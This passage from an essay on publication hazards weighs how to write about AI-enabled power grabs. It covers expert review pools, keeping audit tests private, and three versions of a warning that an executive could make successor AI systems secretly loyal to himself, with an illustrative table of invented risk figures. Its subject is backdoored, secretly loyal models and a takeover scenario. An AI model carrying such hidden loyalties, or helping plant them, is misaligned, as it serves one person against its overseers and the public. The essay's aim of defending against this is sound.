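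The advice about judgement is sound but hard to follow, because people with poor judgement often don't know it. The advice to get feedback from others is more practical. Partnership on AI has suggested a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who would advise researchers on difficult publication decisions. For research on power grabs, the pool should include people who have worked in governments and armies, since an engineer may not know what a general would find useful. It should not consist mainly of AI company staff.

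Less adversarial language should help most by making rivals less suspicious of one another. A chief executive who reads about "power concentration" has less reason to feel accused, or to think that his competitor is planning a coup, than one who reads about "power grabs". The softer phrase does not make operational detail any less useful to a determined plotter. It also covers ordinary inequality and monopoly, so a legislator might not realize that the paper is about power grabs. An author eventually has to say plainly that auditors must be able to investigate the chief executive.

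The preference for audits over threat models is the most useful of the three, but Shevlane and Dafoe note that attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge for their own purposes. They cite Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. When the team used its own detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. A company that publishes its exact audit tests similarly lets a plotter practise against them. It can instead announce what the audit covers and who conducts it, and keep the tests private.

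Auditors also can't design a test for secret loyalties without some account of how a person might plant them, so somebody has to write a detailed threat model, even if only auditors read it.

Experiments need a further restriction. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* objects to one of the horsepox team's reasons for its experiment, which was to show that the synthesis was possible. The same reasoning could justify creating any number of new dangers to prove that they exist. A secretly loyal model in a laboratory is less dangerous than a virus because it can't infect anybody. But now that researchers have shown that narrow secret loyalties are possible, another experiment should tell defenders something more, such as which audits work.

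### One claim in three versions

Suppose a researcher publishes only a one-sentence warning that the head of an AI project could make its successor systems loyal to himself. The warning is an idea hazard for a reader who has never thought of this, and a slight attention hazard for one who has. It contains no detail that would help anyone carry out the plan, but it also doesn't tell defenders how to prevent it.

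In a second version, she adds that outsiders should audit each new system and that no one person should be able to change its training alone. *AI Integrity*, a paper about defending against secret loyalties, takes roughly this approach when it mentions that executives may be tempted to instil them. The idea hazard is the same as in the first version. The second version gives a little more detail, since a reader can infer that a company without these safeguards is vulnerable, but the head of the company already knows that. A legislator now has something specific to ask for, and an executive has some reason to think people will be watching him.

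The third version is a dramatic scenario in which a likeable executive fears that a ruthless rival is about to overtake him. While a crisis distracts his board, he makes the next generation of AI systems loyal to himself, and a few years later he runs the country. The idea is the same, but the story is much easier to remember and will reach many more people, so the attention hazard is larger. The order of events may add some detail about timing. The ruthless rival could make real executives more afraid of one another, and the likeable hero could make the plan tempting.

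The table gives invented numbers for the three versions, again using the first actor, whose *a* is 0.9. The numbers are based on the assumption that the scenario wins the most support for safeguards because it reaches the most voters.

| Version | *c* | *s* after any safeguards | Chance of harm | Chance of harm if no safeguards follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
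| Bare statement | 0.011 | 0.20 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Statement with safeguards | 0.011 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 |
| Dramatic scenario | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.0016 | 0.0027 |

On these numbers, the scenario reduces the risk if it leads to safeguards, but slightly less than the plain statement does, and it does far more damage if nobody acts. It would be the better choice if it cut *s* to 0.1, which might happen in a country where legislators ignore reports but respond to stories.

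She could make the scenario safer by telling it from an auditor's point of view, leaving out the order of the executive's steps, and having the auditor foil the plot by finding the loyalty. Readers would remember a safeguard along with the threat, and an executive might conclude that he would be caught. But the auditor has to succeed for a believable reason. If the test that catches the executive doesn't exist yet, legislators may think they are already protected.
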